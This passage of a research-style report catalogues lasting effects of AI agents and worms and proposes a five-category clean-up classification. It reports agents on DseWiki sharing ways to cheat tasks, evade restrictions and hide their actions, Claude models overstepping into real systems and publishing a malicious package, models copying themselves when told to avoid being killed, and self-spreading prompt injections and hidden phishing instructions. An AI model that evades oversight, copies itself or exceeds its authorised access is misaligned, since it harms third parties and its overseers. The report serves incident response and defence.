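Another descendant, ChainDrop, appeared on 4 August 2026, after attackers took over one maintainer's GitHub account. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 430 compromised packages. The two billion installs in the title are the packages' normal monthly traffic, not the number of infected computers. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* cites the security firm Aikido's higher count of 868 packages and more than 1,380 versions.

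ChainDrop seems to have been a new launch, not a revival of the old chain. In the meantime, GitHub had made several changes that should lower the average number of new cases. GitHub lists an optional second approval before a package goes public, a new version of npm that doesn't run installation scripts by default, and a three-day wait before its update tool proposes a new release, which gives people time to notice a bad release before others adopt it. ChainDrop still spread widely only weeks after the last of these changes, perhaps partly because the approval step is optional and many developers hadn't yet moved to the new npm, which Microsoft was advising them to install.

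A company that has installed an infected package needs to do more than remove it. According to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026), responders at the security firm Sygnia have worked with companies that used their own infected packages internally. When such a company restores a clean system, it may install one of these packages and start the infection again. Sygnia also warns that issuing a new credential doesn't always cancel the old one. When hundreds of credentials are exposed, two teams may replace the same one and both miss another.

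Microsoft found that ChainDrop could leave files in a code project that would restart it when a developer later opened the project with certain tools. In some cases it also tried to install a component that would do damage if someone cancelled a credential it monitored. Cancelling access is normally a safe way to end an effect, but here, doing so before removing the component could trigger the damage. Microsoft recommends replacing credentials from a computer known to be clean.

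A coding agent could help spread such an infection even if it behaves correctly. If a user asks it to repair a failing test and it installs an infected package, the task might end in ten minutes while new infected releases go out under the user's name. Uploading one malicious package, as an Anthropic model did during a security test in 2026, is self-propagation only if the package goes on to infect others.

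### Prompts and programs that copy themselves

Agents take instructions in ordinary language, and they sometimes treat text in an email or file as an instruction from their user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A self-copying prompt is an injected instruction that also leads the agent to pass it on.

*Morris II* was an early demonstration that such prompts could spread through applications built on language models, and *Prompt Infection* showed them passing directly between models that work together. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), which recounts both findings, extends the result to agents built on different software, with the prompts spreading without human action.

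*AgentWorm* (2026), by researchers at five universities in China and Singapore, tested a self-copying attack on a widely used type of agent software. On a controlled testbed with five different models, a single message could start an attack that survived restarts of the agent's session and spread to each new agent the affected one met. The researchers also examined public configurations of the software and found that none enabled the controls that could stop the spread. This suggests that the safeguards people actually use would do little to slow such an attack, though it doesn't show that anyone has attacked those agents.

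These experiments complicate the idea of residue, because whether the same saved file counts as residue depends on who or what reads it. A file normally does nothing by itself, but if it contains text that a later agent will read and obey, it can act as a standing instruction. If that agent then writes the text into other files, the instruction can spread.

The developers of the largest models have begun to report similar results. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for attacking its own models, had found self-copying prompts in simulated agent environments. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied the text into their own emails and files, but OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation. OpenAI plans to train future models to resist such prompts. Outside commentators also want companies to limit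 which agents can write and send content. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Anthropic named AI worms as a threat in an October 2026 report.

Other research looks at the spread of programs or models instead of text. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) covers experiments at Fudan University in Shanghai, in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed." That result is about whether a model will copy itself when pushed to, but a chain also requires the copies to make further copies.

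*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that used a language model to choose its attacks as it moved through a test network, launching independent copies of itself on different kinds of machines. The worm ran entirely on a local model, so it didn't depend on an outside AI service that could detect it and cut it off. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, reports that the makers of such a prototype hope it will help people prepare. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, found that experts disagreed about how alarming this kind of work is.

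The laboratory results show that these chains can run without further involvement from the people who started them. They are much weaker evidence about whether a chain would grow in ordinary use, because the average number of new cases depends on how many other agents each agent interacts with and what those agents are allowed to do, and a testbed fixes both in advance. A growing chain might be harder to stop than the Google Docs worm, because agents from several companies could carry the same text and no single company could revoke it.

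### Messages on a public wiki

The nearest thing to a real case in 2026 came to light in late August, when two researchers searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a Reuters investigation, attributes the edits to OpenAI's agents. No attacker was involved. The agents had used the wiki as a message board to exchange ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and conceal what they had done.

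In June, the wiki's administrators began deleting the pages in alphabetical order. Agents responded by creating backup pages. One agent left a note naming another page to look for if its own disappeared. That page's name began with three Zs, which put it near the end of the deletion order.

Each message was residue, but a later agent could read it, act on it and add more. It is less clear whether the messages were self-propagating. Agents may have written new ones because they had read the old ones, or because OpenAI kept running similar tasks that gave many agents the same reasons to write. The messages would have kept multiplying after the original agents stopped only if reading old messages led agents to write new ones. Checking this would require records of what each agent had read before it wrote, and the wiki's public logs can show only part of that. The administrators could delete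 pages, but only OpenAI could stop its agents from writing more.

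## What AI agents have left behind

Agents can leave lasting effects while doing assigned work, without an attacker's involvement, as happened on DseWiki. These effects can include files, messages, scheduled jobs, running programs, notes in the agents' own memory, edits to instruction files that later agents read, new accounts, access grants and published code. A running program could be residue, a standing instruction or standing access, depending on what it does.

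The user may have asked for the effect, the agent may have left it by accident, or an outsider may have manipulated the agent. The agent may also have pursued its task in a way that its user or developer wouldn't have allowed, which researchers call misalignment. The cause matters a lot for preventing such effects but much less for cleaning them up.

### When a memory becomes an instruction

Suppose a user asks an assistant in March to copy the bookkeeper on one email about an invoice, and the assistant saves a note that says "copy the bookkeeper on invoice emails." The note turns a request about one email into a standing instruction. In June, the user asks for a reply to a supplier about a confidential invoice dispute. The assistant retrieves the note and copies the bookkeeper on the reply.

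Ding and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A stored preference can silently fill in the details of a later tool call. An agent can save steps that worked once and reuse them as a skill where they no longer fit. A summary from months ago can outweigh fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher. For each stored item, they suggest asking what permits it to influence an action and whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. In the invoice example, the assistant turned a request about one email into a policy. Ding and colleagues argue that today's agents don't enforce these boundaries while they run.

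A memory is less predictable than a mailbox rule because it has an effect only if an agent is running, retrieves it and follows it. The assistant might copy the bookkeeper on emails in June but not in July, so a user who checks only one email could easily conclude that nothing is wrong. A memory can also be harder to delete, because the information may survive in something the agent derived from it, such as a summary.

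Zhu and Cai also distinguish lasting memory from lasting authority. The assistant can send mail based on the note about the bookkeeper only if it has permission to send mail. If the user disconnects the mailbox, the note has no effect, but it could take effect again when the user reconnects the mailbox six months later. If the user deletes only the note, the assistant can still send mail for other reasons. A full clean-up has to remove both the note and the permission.

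Users may not have the information they need to do this. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* reports that SpaceXAI launched its workplace agent without bot-specific documentation on how it stores and deletes saved routines and long-term memory. The company's general enterprise terms limit data retention to 30 days after a session ends, with exceptions, but don't establish whether that limit applies to the bot. A bot that writes a monthly report would have to store its routine for about that long to run it again the next month.

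### A monthly report in the wrong channel

In early October 2026, Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, described how an AI agent had posted his bank balances to his colleagues. Heaton (2026) recounts in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* that Mac had set up a personal "CFO" agent to write a monthly report on his accounts. The agent had read-only access to the accounts and instructions to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team." On its first monthly run, it instead posted the report to a channel called "Exec-team" in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. The report included his balance, savings and biggest expenses of the month.

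The agent could post to Mac's work Slack because he had connected it to one of his agents, and all his agents shared the same connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, adds that the agents shared one cloud computer. Read-only access limited what the agent could do at the bank but didn't restrict where it could send the data it read.

The post appeared under Mac's own name, and his head of product assumed that Mac had shared the company's balance on purpose. When Mac confronted the bot, it replied that it would check the channel and delete the post if it was still up (Tangermann, 2026, *Man Says He Was Mortified*), but at least one colleague had already read it.

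The post was residue, the monthly schedule Mac had asked for was a standing instruction, and the Slack connection was standing access. If Mac had only deleted the post, the agent could have made the same mistake a month later. He instead disconnected everything, including Google, his calendars, banking and payments. This ended the access, but presumably also any useful work his agents were doing with it. Removing only the Slack connection would probably have prevented a repeat, but to choose that, he would have needed to know which connections each agent could use.

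### Public copies of private work

A much larger accident became public on 29 September 2026. *PixelLeak*, a report by the security company Glow, describes more than 13,000 internal images that had been publicly visible on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The developers involved worked at over 300 organisations.

Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, describes developers giving coding agents usually harmless tasks in which they had to change something and attach before-and-after screenshots for a reviewer. GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach pictures, so agents created new public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them from the private request for review. Some screenshots showed customer billing records or an internal payments console.

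The reviewer might need the screenshots for ten minutes, but the repository stays public until somebody deletes it. According to Glow, 93% of cases were in repositories under an employee's personal username. Companies that checked only their own GitHub pages would have missed these, and tools that search text for leaked passwords don't read images. A company normally can't delete a repository from an employee's personal account, so it has to ask the employee, who may not know the repository exists.

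Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026) reports that GitHub's tool can now attach images, but that some shared "skill files," which give coding agents instructions for particular jobs, still contain the old workaround. The article is AI-generated, so this detail needs better evidence. If it is right, the screenshots are residue, while the skill file is a standing instruction that could lead agents to keep publishing screenshots after the original reason is gone.

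Agents have also exposed credentials by accident. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read far more of the computer's settings than it needed, exposed live passwords, and repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions. Udinmwen attributes this partly to agents lacking institutional memory and ignoring past warnings, so remembering more might have helped here. Anyone who copies an exposed password can keep using it until the owner changes it, even after the text that contained it is deleted.

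Agents sometimes leave data on their developer's servers. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that a researcher found the Grok Build coding assistant sending users' entire code repositories to company storage. SpaceXAI said in July that it would delete the data. The uploads may have been a product design decision rather than the model's choice, but either way, only the company could delete the copies, and users whose code contained passwords or keys might still have to replace those credentials.

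### Instructions from outsiders

An outsider can also try to make an agent leave something behind. Heaton's article on connected assistants cites research by the security company Barracuda on phishing emails containing text that people can't see but an AI assistant can read. In one example, the attacker used this text to tell an assistant that was summarising mail to add a fake priority task of changing a supplier's bank details.

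The fake task would be residue, but it could lead to a fraudulent payment if a person, or an agent with access to payments, acted on it. The intruder in TrendAI's payment case was trying to achieve roughly the same result, but the fake task wouldn't require taking over a mailbox. The example shows only an attempt and isn't evidence that anyone lost money.

The result could last longer if the assistant saved the hidden text in its memory. Ding and colleagues warn that such a "poisoned" memory can activate long after the attacker's session has ended. Checking the user's latest request for hidden instructions wouldn't catch it, because the instruction is already in the agent's memory. Self-copying prompts also spread to other agents.

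### Claude models on real systems

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of what its Claude models did after reaching real systems during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases on 30 July, and Anthropic added a fourth in a longer assessment in September.

In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

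| Model | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, then used one security company's credentials to get into its live database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Copied user data from a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, deleted a user account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
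| An internal research model | Broke into outside organisations' systems, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outside machine, collected credentials and changed settings to make access easier | The model used up its computing budget |

The Mythos 5 package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. By then, 15 outside systems had run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors who were testing new packages, which probably limited the damage. Removing the package prevented further downloads, but it didn't cancel the credentials the model had already obtained.

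None of the four endings would by itself have undone a change to somebody else's system. When the research model stopped, its attack ended, but someone still had to make sure the remote-control script was gone. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and Anthropic didn't find it until August, so the weakened settings could have stayed in place for about seven months. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

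Inside the real company's system, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with "ctf" in the address, which is short for "capture the flag," the name for this kind of exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them. Such accounts could mislead the next agent into thinking that the system belongs to the exercise. Opus 4.7 did later consider whether the organisers had added one of the users on its list, but it isn't clear that a leftover account gave it the idea.

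### What Anthropic concluded about motive

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that they were offline. By September it had changed its view, and it now attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide what the models had done.

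Anthropic also says that its first report relied too much on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't clearly change what it did. An unambiguous statement that it had reached a live public system stopped it from using its original method, although in 22% of the repeats with that statement it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

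Opus 4.7 usually recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In reruns started from points in the original run, the model took some action against the company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on the system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

The remote-control script and the weakened settings are much like what a human intruder might leave. But if Anthropic is right about motive, the models made these changes to finish their current task, not to come back later. A defender who looks only for signs that somebody plans to return could therefore overlook standing access that an agent left but has no plans to use.

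In Anthropic experiments that may also be relevant to clean-up, researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. It stopped at once in 90% of repeats when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If instructions about tidying up lose their effect in the same way, telling an agent at the start of a long task to delete its temporary accounts may not be enough.

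Giving agents a working way to abandon a task might also prevent some leftovers. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task after accidentally making it impossible, but the abort command didn't work, and the model tried seven more times during the run. When researchers gave the internal research model a way to end its task without a penalty, the model always used it within four turns of finding that its target had gone offline.

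Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. Seven runs of an unusual task provide little evidence about how an assistant that sorts invoices would behave. However, a misconfigured connection isn't necessary for the behaviour to occur. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

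### Running programs and missing rates

An agent may start other programs or delegate part of its work to other agents, and stopping the first agent may not stop them. AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026) warns that a screen can show a task as cancelled while background programs keep running and write to a database minutes later. It recommends checking that each program has ended and blocking late changes to stored data.

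The article's claim that this happens "frequently" is a practitioner's impression, not a measured rate. Public cases probably understate the problem, because a forgotten job that runs every night on someone's computer is much less likely to make the news than a bank balance appearing in Slack.

The figures that Anthropic and Glow have published don't measure whether the effects of an agent's actions persist. In Anthropic's simulated version of the security test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Planting a malicious file counts as severely harmful, but so does deceiving a person, which may leave nothing on any system. A forgotten but harmless test account wouldn't count. The program that ran the simulation was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic expects the rates to be higher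 than in a fixed test.

Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for unauthorised access to real systems and found no further incidents as serious as the four it had reported. It did not search for stray files or jobs. Glow's figure of 13,000 images is a count, and calculating a rate would also require the number of screenshots that agents had handled properly.

Ding and colleagues come closer with a pilot test that scores how well agents update, delete and repair their stored information, as well as the quality of their answers. They propose it partly because research has focused more on helping agents store and retrieve information than on governing or recovering it. The pilot shows which records current memory software fails to provide, but not how often agents leave behind an unwanted job or grant in ordinary use.

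None of these figures measures how often ordinary tasks leave behind something the user didn't request. Researchers could estimate this by comparing the changes in the accounts after each task with what the user asked for. To find out which leftovers matter, they would also have to keep the simulated accounts running after the agent stops, let new mail arrive, and start a second session to see whether the agent acts on anything it saved in the first.

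## A classification by what persists, and a test of it

The earlier cases suggest classifying each effect of an agent's action by what still exists after the task ends. Five categories and three attributes cover most of what an owner needs to know to clean up.

### The five categories

From lowest to highest, the categories are:

1. Nothing remains. The assistant looked up a supplier's address and changed nothing.
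2. Residue. Something remains but does nothing further by itself, such as a folder of invoices.
3. Standing instruction. Something keeps acting on new events, such as a mailbox rule.
4. Standing access. A person or program can act later, such as an accounting program that can still read the mail.
5. Self-propagating effect. Something produces more effects of its own kind in other accounts or systems, such as the npm worms.

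The order reflects how much is still undecided when the task ends. Self-propagating effects rank highest because they can reach people who have never dealt with the agent or its user.

The order doesn't rank effects by harm, so residue such as a leaked bank balance can matter more than a standing instruction.

Whether nothing remains after a task depends on which parts of the world count. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a usable list: changes to accounts, tickets and code repositories; sent messages; deployed software; and changes to information that several agents share.

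The category applies to each effect, not to the agent as a whole. Zhu and Cai list six things that can persist in an agent system: the conversation, an unfinished task, memories, learned skills, changes to the surroundings, and authority to act. They recommend reporting each separately because a "long-term agent" may have only some of them.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) proposes user settings that draw similar lines. A user can forbid an agent to stay after its task, let it stay but not start anything unasked, or let it start things but not move into new apps or gain new access. These settings nest, so forbidding the agent to stay also forbids everything else. Effects don't nest this way, since an app can have access to a mailbox that contains no rules, and a rule can run with no agent or app connected. The settings also concern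 the agent's own presence, such as its access and scheduled jobs. They don't clearly cover a rule that the mail server runs without the agent, or a message the agent has already sent.

### Three attributes

Visibility is who would notice the effect in ordinary use, without searching for it. It could be the owner, other people or nobody.

The ending condition is what stops the effect: its own expiry, a password or session reset, its specific removal, or nothing the owner controls. For example, CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens (CM0077)* (2025) says that administrators can't revoke Microsoft 365 access tokens, so the tokens last until they expire. Residue has no activity to stop, so its ending condition is whatever would remove it. Some effects have several ending conditions, and it helps to record them all.

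The remaining attribute is whether the user asked for this exact effect, not just something similar. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, an approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed, for example because someone had rewritten the approved script.

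Kochar and colleagues demonstrated a related problem in which a user lets an office assistant open files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds one tool that sends email and another that tracks behaviour. Unless the software checks, both tools work as if the user had agreed to them at the start. A "yes" under this attribute is therefore not very informative without a note of what the user agreed to and when.

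Stealth doesn't need its own category, even though intruders put so much effort into it, because a rule, a grant or a file can each be seen or unseen. Proofpoint found some rules that hid all incoming mail, which anyone using the mailbox would soon notice, and others that hid only messages with one subject line. The screenshots in the PixelLeak case were public, yet most of the companies they came from didn't know about them.

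Visibility can also change while the effect stays the same. A rule that archives every message becomes much harder to notice when the mailbox's owner retires, but an administrator would still remove it the same way. A "stealthy" category would group this rule with a forgotten app connection, although deleting the rule would leave the app connected.

### The questions in order

To classify an action, someone lists the differences it made and asks these questions about each one:

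1. Does it still exist after the task ends? If not, nothing remains.
2. If whoever started it stopped, would it keep producing effects of its own kind elsewhere? If so, it is self-propagating.
3. Does it let a person or program do something later that they otherwise couldn't? If so, it is standing access.
4. Does it act on new events without anyone deciding each time? If so, it is a standing instruction. If not, it is residue.
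5. Who would notice it, what would end it, and did the user ask for exactly this?

Questions 2 to 4 run from the highest category down, so the first "yes" determines the category. In a different order, someone might label a worm a standing instruction because it runs whenever a developer installs a package, and never ask whether it spreads.

Sometimes the answer will be unknown. When Waghmare and Sufi had 150 tools reviewed for reversibility, the reviewer left two unrated because there wasn't enough evidence about what the tools did. It seems safer to use the higher of two possible categories until someone finds out, and to record that the answer is a guess.

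### Actions with several effects

If an action has several effects, the highest category among them determines how carefully to treat the action, much as in Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes. The full list of effects still matters because each may need its own clean-up step.

Microsoft describes a good example. In the first half of 2025, a group it calls Storm-2657 took over the accounts of university employees and redirected their salaries. The group left several things behind:

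- A mailbox rule deleted notifications from Workday, the service that held the employee's payroll details. This was a standing instruction.
- The intruder's phone was registered for the second sign-in step, which was standing access.
- The employee's payroll record had the intruder's bank details. This was also a standing instruction, because the payroll system would act on it every payday.
- Other people had phishing emails from the employee's address. These were residue, because the group carried out each new round of phishing itself.

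Microsoft tells victims to reset the password and revoke sessions, then gives separate steps for the phone, the payroll record and the rule. The phone is in the highest category, but if someone removed only the phone, the next salary payment would still go to the intruder.

The case also shows that one effect can hide another. Workday normally notifies employees when their bank details change, so the employee would probably have noticed if the rule hadn't deleted the message. The phishing emails were much more visible, though not to the account's owner. When one went to 500 people at a single organisation, about 10% reported it as suspicious.

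### The invoice request

Suppose a user with a Microsoft 365 mailbox asks an assistant to "sort out this month's invoices," and the assistant does five things:

| Action | Category | Who would notice | What ends it | Did the user ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the mail | Nothing remains | Nobody | Nothing to end | Yes |
| Archives 40 messages | Residue | The user, when looking for one | Moving them back | Yes |
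| Adds a rule that forwards invoices to the bookkeeper | Standing instruction | The bookkeeper | Deleting the rule | For this month at most |
| Connects an expenses app | Standing access | Perhaps nobody | Removing the grant and cancelling the app's tokens | Not explicitly |
| Shares an instruction file that other agents copy | Self-propagating effect | Perhaps nobody | Removing every copy | No |

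Reading the mail may also leave residue. If the assistant marks messages as read, the user may overlook one. If the mailbox is unchanged, the company that runs the assistant may still keep the text on its servers. Kochar and colleagues found that even chat modes described as temporary store conversations for 24 hours in Perplexity, 72 hours in Gemini and 30 days in Claude.

Archiving messages is residue whether there are 40 or 4,000, because the category doesn't depend on the size of the effect. If one of 40 archived invoices was unpaid, the user may forget it, but no further messages will be archived.

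The forwarding rule also leaves residue, because the copies it has sent stay in the bookkeeper's mailbox after the user deletes the rule.

The expenses app can keep reading mail, and it may already have copied some. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* warns that normal steps such as resetting passwords don't work against a malicious app that has consent, because the app is outside the organisation and doesn't need an account there. The same is broadly true of a harmless app that the user no longer wants.

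The instruction file's category depends on what other agents do with it. Suppose it contains a rule about where to save invoices and a request that each agent add the text to its own shared instructions. If agents follow the file but don't copy it, it is a standing instruction. If they copy it and other agents then copy their versions, it is self-propagating, and deleting the original won't stop the spread. Because of this one file, the whole request would get the most careful treatment, even though the user would probably have been satisfied with the first two actions.

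### Testing the classification on past cases

If the classification is useful, an effect's category and ending condition should tell a responder which clean-up step will end it and whether a password reset is enough. The categories suggest these predictions:

- For residue, whoever controls the item can delete it, and a password reset makes no difference.
- For a standing instruction, someone has to remove or correct that particular setting, and a reset makes no difference.
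- For standing access, someone has to cancel whatever the access depends on. A reset is enough only if that is the owner's password.
- For a self-propagating effect, someone has to clean up every copy, and a reset isn't enough.

The table applies these predictions to 13 effects. Ten come from cases in the earlier sections, one from the Storm-2657 intrusions, and two from Mandiant's guide to APT29. Some organisations run their own sign-in server, which confirms users' identities to Microsoft 365 with a digital signature. APT29 stole the certificate used for that signature, so it could sign in as any user, even if their password was changed. The group also removed a licence for advanced auditing from some accounts to hide its activity from monitoring tools.

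One coder assigned all the categories and already knew how the cases had turned out. A predicted step counts as right if responders used or recommended it. A "no" on whether a password reset removes the effect counts as right if the effect survived a reset or needed a separate step.

| Effect | Category | Predicted step; is a reset enough? | What happened or what responders advise | Step; reset |
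|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy companies: rule deleting all mail | Standing instruction | Delete the rule; no | The companies had to delete the rules as well as reset passwords | Right; right |
| APT29: mail folders open to all staff | Standing access | Remove the permission; no | Mandiant has a separate step for this after password changes | Right; right |
| APT29: stolen signing certificate | Standing access | Replace the certificate; no | Mandiant advises replacing it and then cancelling refresh tokens | Partly right; right |
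| APT29: auditing licence removed | Standing instruction (disputed) | Restore the licence; no | Mandiant advises restoring it | Right; right |
| Storm-2657: intruder's phone registered | Standing access | Remove the phone; no | Microsoft lists this separately from the reset | Right; disputed |
| Lookalike email address | Standing access | Nothing the victim controls; no | Proofpoint thinks it still works after the password change | Right; right |
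| Intruder's "test" app | Standing access | Delete the app and its secret; no | The app was still active after a password change | Right; disputed |
| EvilTokens: tokens from a genuine sign-in | Standing access | Reset the password or revoke sessions; yes | Revoking sessions ends them all, but a password change ends only some | Right; wrong |
| Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens | Standing access | Cancel the tokens; no | The thefts stopped when the companies cancelled them | Right; right |
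| Google Docs worm | Self-propagating | Clean up every account; no | Google stopped it centrally, without action by victims | Wrong; untested |
| Shai-Hulud | Self-propagating | Remove every copy; no | Leftover packages can reinfect clean systems | Right; right |
| PixelLeak: public screenshots | Residue (disputed) | Delete the repository; no | The images stay public until someone deletes it | Right; right |
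| Claude Mythos 5: malicious package | Standing access (disputed) | Cancel the stolen credentials; no | Removing the package didn't cancel them | Untested; untested |

### What the test found

The predicted step was right for ten effects, partly right for one, wrong for one and untested for one. This is less impressive than it sounds, because responders who know that an intruder left a mailbox rule hardly need a classification to see that they should delete it. The categories are more useful when people are likely to stop too early, for instance after removing a malicious package that has already collected credentials.

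The results on passwords give no reason to prefer the classification to a much simpler rule. The classification predicted "no" for 12 of the 13 effects. Eight of those predictions were right, two are disputed and two are untested. Always answering "no" would have got the same eight right and avoided the classification's one clear error. The choice of cases probably explains this, because intrusions that end with a password reset rarely lead to long public reports.

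The clear error was about EvilTokens. Its ending condition, "a password or session reset", combines two steps with different results. Under Microsoft's rules, only revoking the sessions is sure to cancel every refresh token, so the classification should record the two steps as separate ending conditions.

It should also record who resets the password and where, because some administrator resets cancel an app's tokens. Microsoft's warning that resets aren't effective against malicious apps therefore seems too broad, unless it refers to the permission itself, which can remain after a reset. For the "test" app, Proofpoint doesn't say who changed the password, and the app may no longer have had a working token even if it was still listed as active.

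The prediction for the Google Docs worm failed because Google could cut off every copy centrally. For self-propagating effects, it would help to ask whether all the copies depend on something one company can switch off. The npm worms also depended on a central registry, but removing packages there didn't remove copies that companies had already saved.

The classification also doesn't show in which order to take the steps. Responders can use it to list the effects they have to deal with, but they still need to know how those effects depend on each other. For the stolen certificate, CISA says that revoking refresh tokens should always come after issuing new certificates. Otherwise, an intruder could presumably use the old certificate to sign in again and get new tokens. In the ChainDrop case, cancelling a credential too early could trigger damage.

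The ending condition was most useful for standing access, which accounts for eight of the 13 effects. The right response was to remove a permission, replace a certificate, delete an app or ask another company for help, depending on the case, and the category alone couldn't have shown which.

Three categories were open to dispute. Removing an auditing licence looks like residue because it leaves no new object behind, but the change keeps affecting what the service records. Public screenshots do nothing by themselves, though someone could argue that a public repository gives everyone standing access to them. Choosing the other category leads to the same step in these two cases.

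The choice matters more for the package that Claude Mythos 5 published. Someone who saw it as a leftover file would delete it and stop, even though the model had already used it to obtain another company's credentials. Anthropic says the model published three versions and registered its own account with a disposable email address, so a full list would include the credentials, the account and each version.

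The phone in the Storm-2657 case handles only the second sign-in step, so after a password reset the intruder has the phone but not the password. The reset might keep the intruder out until the employee falls for another phishing email.

All these judgements need a second coder who doesn't know how the cases ended. Kochar and colleagues checked their taxonomy more thoroughly, using the documented settings of 30 AI products. A language model grouped the settings twice, and two authors compared the resulting 32 types with the taxonomy. Eight types were outside its scope. The check also showed that the taxonomy had no category for settings about human review of a user's data, so the researchers added one. A test on thirteen familiar cases is much less likely to reveal a missing category.

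The cases are also in the table because they were serious enough for someone to investigate. Eight of them involve Microsoft accounts, and three of those come from a single group. Nobody counted the harmless rules, grants and files that agents and people created over the same period, so the table can't show how common each category is or whether higher categories cause more harm.

### Hard cases

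Recording who can end an effect is more useful than recording only that the owner can't. The lookalike address in Proofpoint's payment case has the ending condition "nothing the owner controls," but the email provider could close it. Similarly, if an outside bookkeeper signs in to a company's Microsoft 365 as a guest to use a shared folder, the company can stop sharing the folder, but Microsoft says that only the bookkeeper's own organisation can cancel the bookkeeper's refresh tokens.

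Sometimes the owner's control depends on certain conditions. An administrator can remotely erase a company laptop, but Microsoft says this doesn't work while the laptop is offline, and anyone using it can still open the files stored on it.

A sent message is residue even if people act on it. If an assistant emails a supplier to say that a payment will arrive on Friday, and the supplier ships the goods early, the shipment is the supplier's action. The category of standing instructions would include most email if it covered every message that might influence someone. Ding and colleagues similarly separate what an agent carries forward, such as memories and triggers, from outside consequences such as messages and payments.

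This rule doesn't fit perfectly with the test for self-propagation, which counts a chain even if it needs people to click on links. The cases differ because a correction to the supplier can stop one misleading message from doing more damage, while correcting one recipient does little to stop a chain that has already reached hundreds of others. When a program or another agent will obey a message automatically, no person decides whether to act on it, so "standing instruction" describes the message better.

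Memory is harder to classify because an agent may never read what it saved. In a transcript in *Mind Viruses* (2026), an agent called Aero starts with an empty memory and accepts another agent's idea that the workspace needs clearing. Aero finds the user's credentials, personal budget and research notes, treats them as clutter, and saves a checklist of items to remove. It then asks the other agent for the full instructions before deleting anything.

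If Aero stopped there and nobody read the checklist again, the checklist would be residue. If Aero normally loads its memory at the start of each session, "standing instruction" would be a better label, since the next session could act on the checklist. Aero also wanted to add part of the other agent's instructions to its own instruction file. The effect would be self-propagating if Aero then passed that text on and other agents did the same.

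A reasonable rule is to classify a memory by what the agent's software normally does with it. In one of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes, for example, the user can have the assistant discard each conversation or keep it in an archive that the user can see but the assistant won't recall in later sessions. Such an archive is residue, but with recall turned on, the same text might influence every later task.

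### Comparison with the reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi's classes, from R0 for no effect to R4 for irreversible, put actions in quite a different order. Sending an email to an outsider is R4, the highest class, but it is only residue. A private filing rule would be R1, one of the lowest, but it is a standing instruction. Neither answer is wrong, because the two schemes ask different questions, and every category of persistent effect can fall on either side of the line between restorable and not:

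| Category | The earlier state can be restored | The earlier state can't be restored |
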